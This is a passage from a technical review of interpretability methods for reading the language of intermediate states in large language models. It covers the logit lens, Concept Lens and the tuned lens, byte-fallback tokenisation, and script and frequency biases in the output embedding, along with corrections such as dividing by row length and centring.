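The sample for translation into Chinese also repeats many answers two or three times, because its 353 prompts (120 with German source words, 118 with French and 115 with Russian) all draw on the same list of 139 Chinese words. The published confidence intervals treat the prompts as independent, so they are probably too narrow as a guide to how other words would behave.

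Requiring single tokens limits how far the study's results apply to the rest of the language. Since tokenisers mostly give single tokens to common strings, the list holds short, common words such as 雪 (snow), 山 (mountain) and 花 (flower). It leaves out nearly all technical terms, names and inflected verbs, as well as the two-character words that make up much of modern Chinese. The selected words probably appeared in the model's training data more often than most others, in both languages, and the model may process them differently from rarer words.

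The evidence that tokenisation affects the outcome is mixed. When Llama-2 repeats a Chinese word, that word and its English equivalent rise together in the readout. With German, French and Russian words, the English rises first. Wendler and colleagues suggest that tokenisation may explain the difference, since all the Chinese words are single tokens. However, they also tested Estonian on the smallest Llama-2, and only one of the 99 Estonian words was a single token. Estonian still behaved much like Chinese on the repetition task, overtaking English in the intermediate layers. Perhaps Estonian words collect probability from many short Latin fragments, but German and French words can do that too.

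Researchers can also control the answer by using classification tasks. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Getting More from Less*, follow Wendler and colleagues in requiring obvious, fixed answers, and use labels such as "positive" and "negative". They therefore know exactly which words to look for, but their results depend on a few labels.

### When the first token is a single byte

A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens is too small to include every character in use. Llama-2 therefore reserves 256 tokens for the 256 possible values of a byte, and its tokeniser uses them to spell any character that has no token of its own, a method called byte fallback. The following example shows how it handles 准, the first character of 准备 (preparation).

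1. The tokeniser looks for 准 in the vocabulary and doesn't find it.
2. It takes the character's encoding in UTF-8, the standard way of storing text. This consists of three bytes, written E5 87 86 in hexadecimal.
3. It replaces 准 with three tokens: 0xE5, 0x87 and 0x86.
4. To write 准, the model has to predict these tokens one after another. At the end of the prompt, the lens can show only the first, 0xE5.

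The first byte of a three-byte character holds the first four bits of the character's 16-bit number. The other twelve bits can take any value, so 0xE5 begins 4,096 characters, all of them Han, including 大 (big), 女 (woman) and 山 (mountain). The second byte narrows the choice to 64 characters, and the third identifies the character. Unicode's main block of Han characters has 20,992 places, and six first bytes cover all of them.

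A high probability for 0xE5 therefore shows little more than that the model is about to write one of several thousand Han characters. It doesn't identify the word, its meaning, or even the language, since Chinese and Japanese share many of these characters.

The letter "f" is also a poor clue to "flower", but START("flower") contains a token for the whole word as well. START(准备) contains no token more specific than the byte 0xE5, so if a researcher removes that byte to avoid false matches, the Chinese word can no longer receive a score.

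Byte fallback may also make a word appear too late. Suppose a middle-layer state represents the idea of preparation but not yet any particular characters. The state could plausibly point towards the unembedding row for "prepar", which serves one family of words, but there is no obvious reason for it to point towards the row for 0xE5, which serves thousands of characters with unrelated meanings. The readout would then show English first, even if the state were no closer to English than to Chinese. Nobody seems to have measured this effect, but it would apply to any word whose first token is meaningful in English and only a byte in Chinese.

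Vocabulary could also explain part of the contrast with LLM-jp, whose intermediate layers show the Japanese 準備 as a single token. Llama-2 could only show the word this way if its vocabulary contained it. The difference between the two readouts may come from what the models learned, from their vocabularies, or from both. The original "flower" example avoids this problem because 花 is a single token in Llama-2's vocabulary.

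How much a first byte reveals depends on the script, as the words for "flower" in four languages show:

| Word | First character in UTF-8 | What else begins with the same byte |
|---|---|---|
| flower (English) | 66 | Nothing: the byte is the letter "f" |
| цветок (Russian) | D1 86 | Up to 63 other Cyrillic characters |
| फूल (Hindi) | E0 A4 AB | Characters of Devanagari, Bengali, Tamil, Thai and other scripts |
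| 花 (Chinese) | E8 8A B1 | 4,095 other Han characters |

Fallback only happens when a character has no token. An alphabet needs only a few dozen tokens, so even a small vocabulary can usually include them all. Chinese needs thousands, and a vocabulary built mainly from English text will leave many out. Tokenisers also differ on the same script, and Llama-3 splits Devanagari characters that Llama-2 keeps whole. When the first token is the byte E0, a reader can't tell from the readout whether the model is about to write Hindi or Thai.

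### Scoring whole concepts

Some newer methods try to look beyond single tokens. *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026) addresses the problem that synonyms and translations have separate rows in the unembedding matrix, so their scores don't show what they have in common. The method explains each score through features that several rows share. It calculates how much each feature raises or lowers a token's logit and reports the part they don't explain. This could show that two translations score highly for the same reason. But it still explains token scores, so it doesn't give 准备 its own row in the matrix.

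*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) introduces Concept Lens, which scores phrases directly. In the paper's example, the prompt asks for the boundary around an object whose gravity can trap light. The answer is "event horizon", but to find it the model should first work out that the object is a black hole. At layer 24 of Llama-3.1-8B, the Jacobian lens ranks the token "black" eighth, but that token could equally belong to "black coffee". Concept Lens tries to recover the whole phrase "black hole" in two stages.

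The first stage proposes candidate concepts by taking tokens from the top 100 of an existing lens's ranking and using each as the first token of a concept. The method gives the model the original prompt, then an instruction to name a concept, then the chosen token, and the model completes the phrase. A concept can have up to four tokens, and the method keeps at most 25 candidates per layer.

The second stage gives each candidate $C$ a vector. The method inserts $C$ into a fixed text that asks the model to remember the concept and then continues with "The capital of France is Paris". It collects the states $h_t(C)$ at positions $t$ in this continuation, subtracts the average state $\mu_t$ at each position, and forms a weighted mean:

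$$v_C = \sum_t \alpha_t\,\bigl(h_t(C) - \mu_t\bigr).$$

Only the concept changes from one text to the next, so what remains after the subtraction should mostly reflect the concept. The weights $\alpha_t$ come from 300 single-token words, for which the lens already supplies a target direction. The method passes both $v_C$ and the original state through the lens's matrix and the final normalisation, and measures how closely their directions agree. It scores single tokens in the same way, after dividing each token's row by its length, so that phrases and tokens can be ranked together.

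A test with split words suggests that the second stage works. Gong and colleagues took 500 words that are single tokens in all five of their models and forced each into two pieces, such as "air" and "port". The vector derived from both pieces was closest to the original word's direction in 98.0 to 99.8 percent of cases, compared with 29.0 to 58.2 percent when they used only the first piece. The test covers common words that the models normally see whole, so accuracy may be lower for rare phrases.

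The main evaluation uses 2,400 fill-in prompts and five models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. Each prompt describes a concept without naming it and asks for one of its properties. Every concept takes two to four tokens in all five models. Rank@10 is the percentage of prompts for which the concept ranks in the top ten, with tokens included in the ranking, in at least one layer of a middle range that Gong and colleagues fixed beforehand. The average across models was 36.6 percent with the Jacobian lens and 54.5 percent with R-lens, a variant designed to read early layers better. Template Lens, which prepares vectors for a fixed list of concepts, reached 21.7 percent.

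Most of the gap between Concept Lens and Template Lens comes from Template Lens's list of candidates. Even with 38,400 entries, the list contained only 25.7 percent of the target concepts, so no scoring method could have done better than that. When Gong and colleagues made sure the target was always among the candidates, Concept Lens with the Jacobian lens averaged 89.0 percent and Template Lens averaged 74.0 percent, so Concept Lens still led, but by a smaller relative margin.

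In the headline figures, each concept also has many opportunities to be found, since the middle range spans 26 to 52 layers depending on the model. A random ranking succeeded in fewer than 0.1 percent of cases, so chance explains almost none of the successes. But the figures don't measure how often a single state yields the right concept. At layer 44 of Qwen3.6-27B, which Gong and colleagues used for a comparison with another method, Concept Lens found the target in 1.1 percent of cases with the Jacobian lens and 2.8 percent with R-lens. They point out that this layer lies just before the range where first tokens become easy to read.

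The vectors also affect what the model does. Gong and colleagues replaced one concept's vector in the states with another's. Depending on the model and lens, this brought the second concept's answer into the top ten in 27.6 to 60.9 percent of trials. Random vectors of matched size did so in at most 4.8 percent.

### What the candidate search may favour

Concept Lens can only find a concept that its first stage has proposed. Because the model has the full prompt as input at that stage, it may suggest "black hole" by solving the puzzle from the text, whether or not the state under study contains the idea. Gong and colleagues tested this by running the search without any initial tokens from the lens, using R-lens for the scoring. The search still proposed the target in 43.0 to 70.6 percent of cases. The average Rank@10 was 47.2 percent, compared with 54.5 percent when the lens supplied the first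 tokens. In Qwen3.6-27B, the search did better without these tokens.

The scoring stage does respond to the state. When Gong and colleagues swapped the states between pairs of prompts about different concepts and kept the candidates fixed, the share of targets among the ten best candidates fell from between 61 and 88 percent to between 1 and 11 percent. However, even with the correct state, the target came first in only 5 to 13 percent of cases, perhaps partly because variants such as plurals ranked above it. A researcher who trusted the top phrase would usually have the right subject area but the wrong concept.

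The tokeniser also still has some influence on the search. If a concept's first token isn't in the lens's top 100, the concept can't become a candidate. Four tokens are enough for most English phrases, but where the tokeniser splits characters into bytes, four tokens may cover only one or two characters. Because the search keeps the most probable completions, it favours familiar phrases over unusual ones. It also drops a candidate when a longer one begins with the same tokens, so it would drop "New York" if it kept "New York City".

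Results also vary with the wording of the prompt. Gong and colleagues rewrote 1,518 of the prompts in three ways without changing the concepts or answers. Rank@10 ranged from 43.0 to 56.3 percent in Gemma-3-12B but never exceeded 4.2 percent in Qwen3-14B. They suggest that Qwen may not consistently form the intermediate concept with these prompts. Alternatively, the lens may have failed to read a concept that was there. The scores are consistent with both explanations.

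For questions about latent language, the largest concern is that the whole procedure is in English, including the target concepts, the instructions for proposing candidates and the text used to derive their vectors. If a state represented a black hole in no particular language, the search would probably still return the English phrase. A researcher could skip the search and supply translations, scoring "black hole" and 黑洞 against the same state. Both languages would then have a candidate, but the vectors would still come from an English sentence that follows the concept. By that point, the model may have kept the meaning of 黑洞 but lost most of the information that the word was Chinese.

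## Script and frequency bias in the output embedding

The scores for "flower" and 花 may not be comparable, even when both are single tokens read at the end of the same prompt. One word's row in the unembedding matrix may be longer than the other's, or may lie closer to a direction that most hidden states share. Either difference can raise a word's score without the hidden state matching that word any better.

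### How a long row can beat a better match

Write $\hat h$ for the normalised state and $u_t$ for the row of token $t$. The logit is a product of two lengths and a cosine:

$$z_t = \hat h \cdot u_t = \|\hat h\|\;\|u_t\|\;\cos(\hat h, u_t).$$

The length of the state is the same for every token in a readout. The cosine measures how closely the row and the state point in the same direction. The length of the row, usually called its norm, comes from training and does not depend on the prompt.

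In an invented example, the state has length 10. One row has length 1.2 and a cosine of 0.05 with the state, so its logit is 0.60. Another row has length 0.8 and a cosine of 0.07, so its logit is 0.56. The first row's token ranks higher even though the second row has the higher cosine. If the second row's cosine were 0.50, its logit would be 4.0 and its token would rank well above the first.

When both cosines are positive, token $a$ beats token $b$ if

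$$\frac{\|u_a\|}{\|u_b\|} > \frac{\cos(\hat h, u_b)}{\cos(\hat h, u_a)}.$$

Here the first row is 1.5 times as long and the second matches the state 1.4 times as well, so the first gets the higher logit. If the second row's cosine were 0.50, it would match ten times as well, and the first would have to be ten times as long to get an equal logit. Row length should therefore matter most where the state matches no row strongly, which is probably common in early and middle layers. This is an inference from the formula, because the studies that link row length to script measured its effect on final outputs.

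Gurgurov and colleagues warned that readouts from early layers can be poorly calibrated. They used only the last ten layers to avoid the weakest readouts, so their lens results don't cover the earlier layers.

A long row lowers a token's logit when the cosine is negative. At a cosine of −0.05, the row of length 1.2 scores −0.60 and a row of length 0.8 scores −0.40. But researchers look at the top of the ranking, where long rows with positive cosines gather, and softmax raises a token's probability more for a high logit than it reduces it for an equally low one. Suppose a state of the largest Llama-2 pointed in a random direction and so contained no information. Ignoring the gains, a token's logit would vary around zero with a standard deviation about equal to its row's length, and the average of $e^{z_t}$ would be about $e^{\|u_t\|^2/2}$. A row of length 1.75, one standard deviation above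 Llama-2's mean of 1.52, would then get about 1.5 times as much probability as a row of average length.

### Row lengths by script

Language models sometimes slip into the wrong language, such as by putting Chinese characters into a Hebrew sentence. In *Language Confusion Gate*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied the points where this can happen. In Qwen3-8B, a token from the wrong language ranked first at 56.74 percent of these points, but a token from the right language was among the top three at 99.29 percent of them. In such close contests, a slightly longer row in the output embedding could decide which token ranks first.

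They sorted each model's vocabulary by script and calculated what percentage of each group's tokens had row lengths in the top 5 percent of the whole vocabulary:

| Script group | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Llama 3.1-8B | Gemma 3-12B | GPT-OSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latin | 4.61 | 5.50 | 5.95 | 5.04 | 7.00 |
| Chinese and Japanese | 10.74 | 6.52 | 4.38 | 0.94 | 0.00 |
| "Low-resource" | 0.14 | 0.07 | 1.34 | 2.40 | 0.00 |

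If row length had nothing to do with script, every figure would be close to 5. The "low-resource" group falls well below that in all five models. Its name is misleading because the group includes every token in a script other than Latin, Chinese or Japanese, so it covers Russian, Arabic and Korean. The Latin group includes languages with little training data as well as English.

Zhang, Huang and colleagues write that Latin and Chinese or Japanese tokens consistently dominate the longest rows. Chinese and Japanese tokens do so only in the two Qwen models. They are scarce among the longest rows in Gemma 3 and absent from them in GPT-OSS.

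The paper also cautions that row length cannot explain confusion between English and Chinese, since both have long rows, or between two low-resource languages, since both have short ones. This matters for research on latent language, where the usual question is whether a middle layer favours English over Chinese. In Qwen3-8B, row length would if anything favour Chinese. But the table suggests that length could give English an advantage in Gemma 3 and GPT-OSS, so the caveat may not hold for those models.

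The figures describe only the longest rows, so they don't show how long a typical Chinese or English row is, or which of two particular words has the longer row. A researcher can compare "flower" and 花 by computing the lengths of their rows from the model's weights, without running the model.

### How many tokens each script has

Researchers often add up the probabilities of all tokens in a script to see which script a layer favours. The number of tokens in each script then affects the result, even if every row has the same length. Zhang, Huang and colleagues give the counts for Qwen3:

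| Group | Tokens | Share of vocabulary |
|---|---|---|
| Latin | 94,666 | 62.3% |
| Chinese and Japanese | 27,658 | 18.2% |
| Other scripts | 19,257 | 12.7% |
| Symbols | 10,355 | 6.8% |
| Total | 151,936 | 100% |

A uniform readout contains no information, but it would give Latin script about 62 percent of the probability, more than three times the total for Chinese and Japanese. On a plot of script totals, this would look like a preference for Latin. *Language Defaults Before Content* (Qian and Scherrer, 2026) reports a Latin total near 50 percent through layer 15 of Gemma 3 4B, but for the same reason that figure means little without the share of Latin tokens in Gemma's vocabulary.

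Counting tokens by script also means deciding how to treat tokens that hold only part of a character. Zhang, Huang and colleagues infer the script from the bytes where they can and otherwise count the token as a symbol. This decision affects some languages far more than others. In *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?*, Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2026) ran the tokeniser of Qwen3.8, a later model with a larger vocabulary, on text in 33 languages. Bytes from split characters made up 0.003 percent of the tokens in Russian text, 0.44 percent in Chinese web text and 45 percent in Amharic. A script total that counts only complete characters would therefore miss almost half of the tokens in Amharic text.

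The number of tokens in a script has no direct effect on a comparison between two single-token words.

### A direction for common tokens

The output layer can also favour tokens that are common in the training data. In GPT-2, part of this preference comes from a learned vector $b$, the bias, which the final normalisation adds after applying its gains $\gamma$. The logit is therefore

$$z_t = u_t \cdot \left(\gamma \odot \frac{h - \mathrm{mean}(h)}{\mathrm{std}(h)}\right) + u_t \cdot b.$$

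The second term adds a fixed amount to each token's logit, which varies by token but not by prompt. The amount is also the same at every layer, because the logit lens reuses the final normalisation.

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head*, showed that this term reflects word frequency. In the smallest GPT-2, the correlation between $u_t \cdot b$ and a word's frequency in the training text was 0.78. When they removed $b$, the model gave less probability to common words and more to rare ones. Its average predictions moved further from the actual word frequencies, and the KL divergence between the two distributions rose from 0.14 to 0.83. In the two largest GPT-2 models, the divergence rose only from 0.14 to 0.17. The original logit lens post used the largest GPT-2, so this term probably had little effect on the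 readouts it reported.

The same study found that in BERT, an earlier model that fills in missing words, the states were almost at right angles to $b$ just before the model added it (mean absolute cosine 0.08). The preference for common words therefore came mostly from the output layer, and a lens applied to such a state would show a preference that the state did not contain.

Further training can also change the fixed term. When Kobayashi and colleagues trained the smallest GPT-2 on abstracts of machine-learning papers, the correlation between $u_t \cdot b$ and word frequency in the abstracts rose from 0.38 to 0.62. Some of the change in a model's intermediate readouts after fine-tuning may therefore come from the output layer.

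Llama, Qwen and Gemma models use a normalisation without a bias vector, RMSNorm, so they lack the fixed term. They can still favour common tokens, as Cho, Sakai and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Token Probability Encoding in Output Embeddings*, showed with a short derivation:

1. For a prompt $x$, the log-probability of token $t$ is $u_t \cdot \hat h_x - \log Z_x$, where $Z_x$ is the sum over the vocabulary in the denominator of softmax.
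2. Averaging over many prompts turns the first part into $u_t \cdot \bar h$, where $\bar h$ is the average final state.
3. The average of the second part, $B$, is roughly the same for every token.
4. If the logarithm of a token's average probability $\alpha_t$ is close to the average of its log-probabilities, then

$$\log \alpha_t \approx u_t \cdot \bar h - B.$$

The approximations work best when the vocabulary is large and the logits are small and close together. Under these conditions, the tokens that a model predicts most often are those whose rows point furthest along the average final state, even if the model has no bias vector. Cho and colleagues used linear regression to predict the log-probabilities from the output embedding rows of GPT-2, GPT-2 XL, Pythia-2.8B and GPT-J, with adjusted $R^2$ values between 0.86 and 0.89. They could also raise or lower a token's average probability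 by a factor of up to 20 by moving its row along the direction they had found, with little effect on other tokens.

The derivation concerns final states, but its first two steps also apply to the lens. At layer $\ell$, the average logit of a token is $u_t \cdot \bar h_\ell$, where $\bar h_\ell$ is that layer's average normalised state. If $\bar h_\ell$ points roughly the same way as the final average, common tokens gain an advantage before the prompt has any effect; otherwise, the advantage goes to other tokens, possibly rare ones. The resulting gap between a lens's average readout and the final layer's is the marginal bias, which a fitted lens can correct.

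Gupta and colleagues found that the ten most frequent tokens dominated the top predictions in early layers. But they used the tuned lens, which is trained to match the model's final output. When a state contains little information about the next token, the best guess is the model's average output, which favours common tokens. Their result therefore isn't evidence that the plain logit lens has the same bias.

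### Row length and frequency

Recent measurements do not show a consistent relationship between a token's frequency and the length of its row, so dividing by length cannot be relied on to correct for frequency as well.

- Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*, examined OLMo-1B, an open model, after 10,000 training steps. Output-row length rose with a token's frequency in English text up to about 10,000 occurrences and then fell for the most common tokens.
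- In the smallest GPT-2, rarer tokens tend to have longer rows, according to Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*. They used a token's position in the vocabulary as a rough measure of how rare it is.
- In Qwen3.8-27B, Zhang, Tong and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.03 between output-row length and frequency.

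Qwen's training data is not public, so the last result relies on token frequencies estimated from 540 MB of public text and an assumed mixture of languages and subjects. Errors in these estimates could make a real relationship undetectable. However, the same estimates had a correlation of 0.68 with the lengths of the rows in the model's input embedding, the vectors that represent tokens before the first layer, so they were good enough to reveal a relationship in that matrix.

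Single-byte tokens behave differently. Among those that encode parts of split characters, the correlation between frequency and output-row length was 0.55 in both Qwen models that Zhang, Tong and colleagues tested and 0.64 in MiniCPM5-2B, but only 0.06 in MiniMax-M3.1-Flash. So in some models, row length may favour scripts whose characters begin with common bytes.

The finding for Qwen3.8-27B is compatible with the frequency direction, because a common token can have a short row if the row points towards the average final state. It is also compatible with a difference between scripts. The longest rows could belong mostly to a few scripts even if row length had little to do with frequency across the whole vocabulary. But the finding weakens the conjecture that English rows are longer because English tokens are more common, since being common does not seem to make an output row longer in this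 model.

### Dividing by row length

The most direct correction for row length is to divide each logit by it:

$$z'_t = \frac{\hat h \cdot u_t}{\|u_t\|} = \|\hat h\| \cos(\hat h, u_t).$$

In the invented example, the division changes the scores from 0.60 and 0.56 to 0.50 and 0.70, so the better match now ranks first. Zhang, Huang and colleagues show a real case from Qwen3-8B in which some of the highest-ranked tokens were from the wrong language. After the division, those tokens dropped out of the top ten.

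Because row length explains only some of the errors, they used the adjusted scores as training targets for a small network, the Language Confusion Gate, rather than to choose the model's next word. The gate predicts which scripts are acceptable at each step. With it, the share of Qwen3-30B-A3B's translations that contained unwanted Latin characters fell from 4.4 to 0.4 percent. This drop is the effect of the whole gate, including its rules for when not to intervene, so it doesn't show how much the division contributed. The gate also reads only the final state.

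Concept Lens also divides by row length, and does so in intermediate layers. But its evaluation was in English, so the results don't show whether the division makes comparisons between scripts fairer.

Division also stops the adjusted lens from reproducing the model's own output at the last layer, because the model learned to use row lengths in its predictions. Turning the adjusted scores into probabilities is questionable too, since division changes the spread of the logits and therefore how peaked the softmax distribution is. The adjusted scores are better for ranking tokens than for plotting probabilities.

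The division can also promote tokens that the model never learned to use. MiniCPM5-2B has 478 reserved tokens with identical output rows, each of length 0.385. If a middle-layer state pointed along that shared direction, all 478 tokens could rise together in the adjusted ranking. In the smallest GPT-2, by contrast, many poorly trained tokens have unusually long rows, so the division would tend to lower their rank.

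### Centring the rows

The rows of an unembedding matrix usually share a component. In the smallest GPT-2, the average cosine between a row and the mean row $\bar u$ is 0.518. Centring, which subtracts $\bar u$ from every row, removes this component.

Centring does not change the probabilities from an ordinary softmax readout. It subtracts the same amount, $\bar u \cdot \hat h$, from every logit, and softmax depends only on the differences between logits. *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining* (Stollenwerk, Lokrantz and Hertzberg, 2026) relies on this to centre the rows after each training step, which keeps the logits from growing too large without changing the model's probabilities. Centring alone therefore can't correct a script bias in those probabilities.

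Gemma 2 is an exception because it limits its logits with the function $30\tanh(z/30)$ before softmax. This function maps logits of 29 and 31 to values about 0.8 apart. If centring first lowered them to −1 and 1, they would stay about 2 apart. Centring can therefore change the readout in such a model, but the change is unrelated to script.

Centring does matter before a division by row length. Suppose the shared component adds 6 to every logit. Softmax ignores it. But if a researcher divides by row lengths of 1.2 and 0.8, the shared part becomes 5.0 for one token and 7.5 for the other. The token with the shorter row gains 2.5, which softmax would turn into a factor of about 12, from a component that had no effect before. Centring first avoids this error:

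$$z''_t = \frac{\hat h \cdot (u_t - \bar u)}{\|u_t - \bar u\|}.$$

Yamagiwa and colleagues found a related effect in the smallest GPT-2. Dividing the rows by their length almost eliminated the correlation between the original and new values of $u_t \cdot b$, the term that reflects frequency, but the correlation remained strong if they centred the rows first. They wanted to keep the frequency information because they were looking for meaningful tokens to describe the model's attention heads and regarded improbable tokens as less interpretable. For a researcher who wants to remove frequency bias, centring followed by division would leave much of it in place. Yamagiwa and colleagues worked with the weights of attention heads, so their results don't show how well the method works on the states of intermediate layers.

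Centring each script separately would remove a genuine preference for Chinese along with any bias towards Chinese tokens. If $\bar u_S$ is the mean row of script $S$, the script's average logit is $\bar u_S \cdot \hat h$, and centring subtracts it so that every script has the same average. But this average should rise when the model is about to write in that script.

### Subtracting one score from another

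The difference between two tokens' logits,

$$z_a - z_b = (u_a - u_b) \cdot \hat h_\ell,$$

does not depend on any component that all rows share. Researchers already use such differences in intermediate layers. The margin between translating and copying in the study by Körner and colleagues is one example, although it combines the scores of several tokens.

The difference between two tokens' logits still depends on their row lengths. In GPT-2 it also includes the fixed term $(u_a - u_b) \cdot b$. This term is the same at every layer, so a researcher can remove it by measuring how the difference changes between layers. That does not remove the effect of row length. Suppose the state has length 10, the rows have lengths 1.2 and 0.8, and both cosines rise from 0.02 to 0.10. The difference between the logits grows from 0.08 to 0.40. On a plot, this would look like a growing preference for the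 first token, although both tokens' cosines with the state rose equally.

A neutral prompt can provide another baseline. Subtracting the logits that the same layer produces for a prompt $x_0$ gives

$$z_t(x) - z_t(x_0) = u_t \cdot \bigl(\hat h_\ell(x) - \hat h_\ell(x_0)\bigr).$$

This removes the fixed term and the advantage a token gets from what the two states share. Averaging over many neutral prompts would make the baseline less dependent on the choice of text. But the length of a token's row in the output embedding still scales the remaining difference.

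Choosing the neutral prompts is the harder problem. For the "fleur" prompt, a natural baseline would be other translations from French into Chinese. If the model does use English for all of them, their states would share an English component, and the subtraction would remove it, hiding the effect the researcher wanted to measure. If the baseline prompts were unrelated English sentences, the subtraction might instead remove features of English text that have nothing to do with translation. Subtracting a baseline isolates what is specific to a prompt, but it can't show whether the part removed was a bias of the lens or a real tendency of the model.

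*Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) applies the logit lens to difference vectors in layers 16 to 32. Chinese, Japanese and German terms were so common among the top 100 tokens that the search lists had to include translations into those languages. The readout therefore still mixed scripts after taking a difference. The study did not test a correction for row length, so it is unclear whether these terms reflected the content of the vectors or an advantage in the output layer.

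Its method also normalises each difference vector before multiplying by the unembedding matrix. This scales every vector to a standard size, so a tiny difference that is mostly noise could produce logits as large as those from a meaningful one. Subtracting the logits of two separately normalised states avoids this, because a small difference between the states stays small in the logits.

### Dividing by vocabulary share

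A researcher can divide each script's total probability by that script's share of the vocabulary, so that a uniform readout scores 1 for every script. With Qwen3's vocabulary, a layer that gave 70 percent of the probability to Latin and 15 percent to Chinese and Japanese would score about 1.1 and 0.8, a much smaller gap than the one between the raw totals.

Dividing by vocabulary share works well for nearly uniform readouts and badly for confident ones. If the model gives 花 a probability of 0.95 as the next token, Chinese and Japanese score 5.2, but if it gives "flower" the same probability, Latin scores 1.5. The probability of a single well-supported token has little to do with how many other tokens use the same script, so the division exaggerates preferences for scripts with few tokens. A safer option is to plot the raw totals and mark each script's vocabulary share as a reference line.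 Qian and Scherrer report uncorrected totals for intermediate layers, so such a line would be easy to add to their plots.

Even a corrected script total would not identify a language, because Latin script covers English, French and German, and Chinese and Japanese share many characters. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026), a study of models that reason in Japanese, therefore compares only English with non-English tokens across layers. Manual inspection showed that the non-English tokens were mostly Japanese in CAT-Thinking but included many Chinese tokens in Qwen-3 and Swallow.

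## Why intermediate layers do not fit the output layer, and the tuned lens

Training fits the output layer only to final-layer states, so the layer could decode a middle-layer state incorrectly even if it had no bias toward any script or common token.

### What the logit lens leaves out

Write $F_k$ for everything that layer $k$ adds to the residual stream at the last position of the prompt. In a model with $L$ layers, the final state is

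$$h_L = h_\ell + R_\ell, \qquad R_\ell = F_{\ell+1} + F_{\ell+2} + \dots + F_L.$$

The logit lens puts zero in place of $R_\ell$, a choice that Belrose and colleagues call somewhat arbitrary. An ordinary linear regression over many texts makes clear what the lens discards, because it splits the later updates into three parts:

$$R_\ell = \bar R_\ell + B_\ell\,(h_\ell - \bar h_\ell) + e_\ell.$$

Here $\bar R_\ell$ is the average of the later updates, $\bar h_\ell$ is the average state, and $B_\ell$ is the matrix that best predicts the rest of the update from the state. The remainder $e_\ell$ contains the results of nonlinear computation in later layers and information that attention has yet to bring in from earlier positions. Leaving out $e_\ell$ is reasonable, since the lens is meant to show the model before it has done that computation. The other two parts look more like differences of format,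 although the distinction is not sharp, because a later layer can also do useful computation with a linear map.

The simplest fault is that the logit lens leaves out the average change made by later layers. Suppose the later layers lower the logits of rare tokens by 6 on every prompt. The model's final output is fine because it includes this correction. A lens at a middle layer omits it, so rare tokens look about 400 times more probable relative to common ones than they do in the final output.

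Representational drift is a change in the directions that carry information. To measure it, Belrose and colleagues computed a covariance matrix for each layer of Pythia 12B. This matrix roughly describes the layer's format by recording how strongly each pair of entries in its state varies together across many texts. After they removed two unusually large entries, the similarity between layers fell smoothly with distance. The final layer often differs sharply even from the layers just before it, which is a problem for the logit lens because it treats every state as a final one. In Pythia-6.9B they also skipped one layer at a time. Skipping the first layer ruined the model's predictions, but skipping any other barely raised the loss. Neighbouring layers therefore seem to share most of their format, with the mismatch building up over many layers.

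A few very large entries, known as outlier dimensions, can distort the logit lens's readings through normalisation. For example, suppose a state has 4,096 entries, as in the smallest Llama-2, and 4,094 of them have a size of about 1 while two have a size of 500. The root mean square is then about 11 instead of 1, so normalisation shrinks the ordinary entries by a factor of 11. If those entries gave one token a lead of 5.5 nats over another, the lead falls to 0.5 nats. The two large entries still have a size of about 45 after normalisation. If they hardly vary between prompts, a token whose unembedding row has 0.05 more than another's in one of those dimensions gains more than 2 nats on every prompt. The learned gains can dampen large entries, but only in the way that suits final states.

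Real models have such entries, including two in Pythia 12B that appear at layer 4 and dominate the covariance. According to *All Bark and No Bite* (2021), such entries respond strongly to full stops and to the first position of a text. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2 and of RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, the states of any two tokens in first position had an average cosine above 0.99, compared with averages of 0.62 and 0.56 for tokens elsewhere. *Outliers Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers Are Driven by Frequency* (2022) links the outliers in BERT and RoBERTa to how common a token is in the training data, and for some outliers the link is strongest in the middle layers. The state could therefore make a readout favour common or rare tokens, even if the rows of the output layer had no frequency bias.

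### Marginal bias and other failures

Belrose and colleagues measured how far these faults shift the readout on average. Let $\bar p(v)$ be the probability that the final layer gives to token $v$, averaged over all positions in a corpus, and let $\bar q_\ell(v)$ be the same average for the lens at layer $\ell$. The marginal bias is the KL divergence between them:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\bar p \,\|\, \bar q_\ell) = \sum_v \bar p(v)\,\log_2 \frac{\bar p(v)}{\bar q_\ell(v)}.$$

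A layer's predictions can be very uncertain, or often wrong, and still have no marginal bias, provided that they give every token the right probability on average. For example, a lens that returned the corpus average for every state would have no marginal bias, but its output would contain no information about the state.

In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the bias was around 4 to 5 bits in most layers. This means that the tokens the final layer predicts get around 16 to 32 times less probability through the lens, on a weighted geometric average. For comparison, Pythia 12B is 75 times larger than Pythia 160M, but their final outputs differ by only 0.0068 bits in how common each token is, a factor of less than half a percent.

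Belrose and colleagues concluded that one can't interpret such readouts as a belief that the model revises as evidence comes in. A rational belief should not move in a predictable direction, and anyone who knew the bias could bet against the lens and win on average. This argument assumes that a middle-layer state is a forecast of the next token. If the state represents something else, such as the meaning of a word, it need not follow the rules for forecasts, but then the lens's probabilities aren't forecasts either.

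The logit lens had already worked poorly on GPT-Neo. In 2021 nostalgebraist tried to fix this by running the intermediate state through the model's last layer before the output layer, which helped only partly. In an example from Belrose and colleagues, the readouts of GPT-Neo-2.7B made no sense before layer 21.

The logit lens failed in another way on BLOOM and OPT-125M, a small model from Meta. In more than half of their layers, the top token was often the input token instead of a plausible next one. Both models use a single matrix to turn tokens into vectors and vectors into scores, so a state that still resembles its input vector scores highly on the input token. The shared matrix can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-2 also has one and its readouts almost never repeat the input. In the "fleur" prompt, the last input token is a quotation mark, so a lens with this fault would show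 a quotation mark and hide both "flower" and 花.

These measurements date from 2023, but newer models also reach their final output late. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, applied the logit lens to four Qwen 2.5 models and Llama-3.1-8B on 500 yes/no questions. The median divergence from the final distribution fell below 0.1 nats only in the last one to three layers. They computed this divergence separately for each prompt, so it includes both bias and the effect of computation still to come in later layers.

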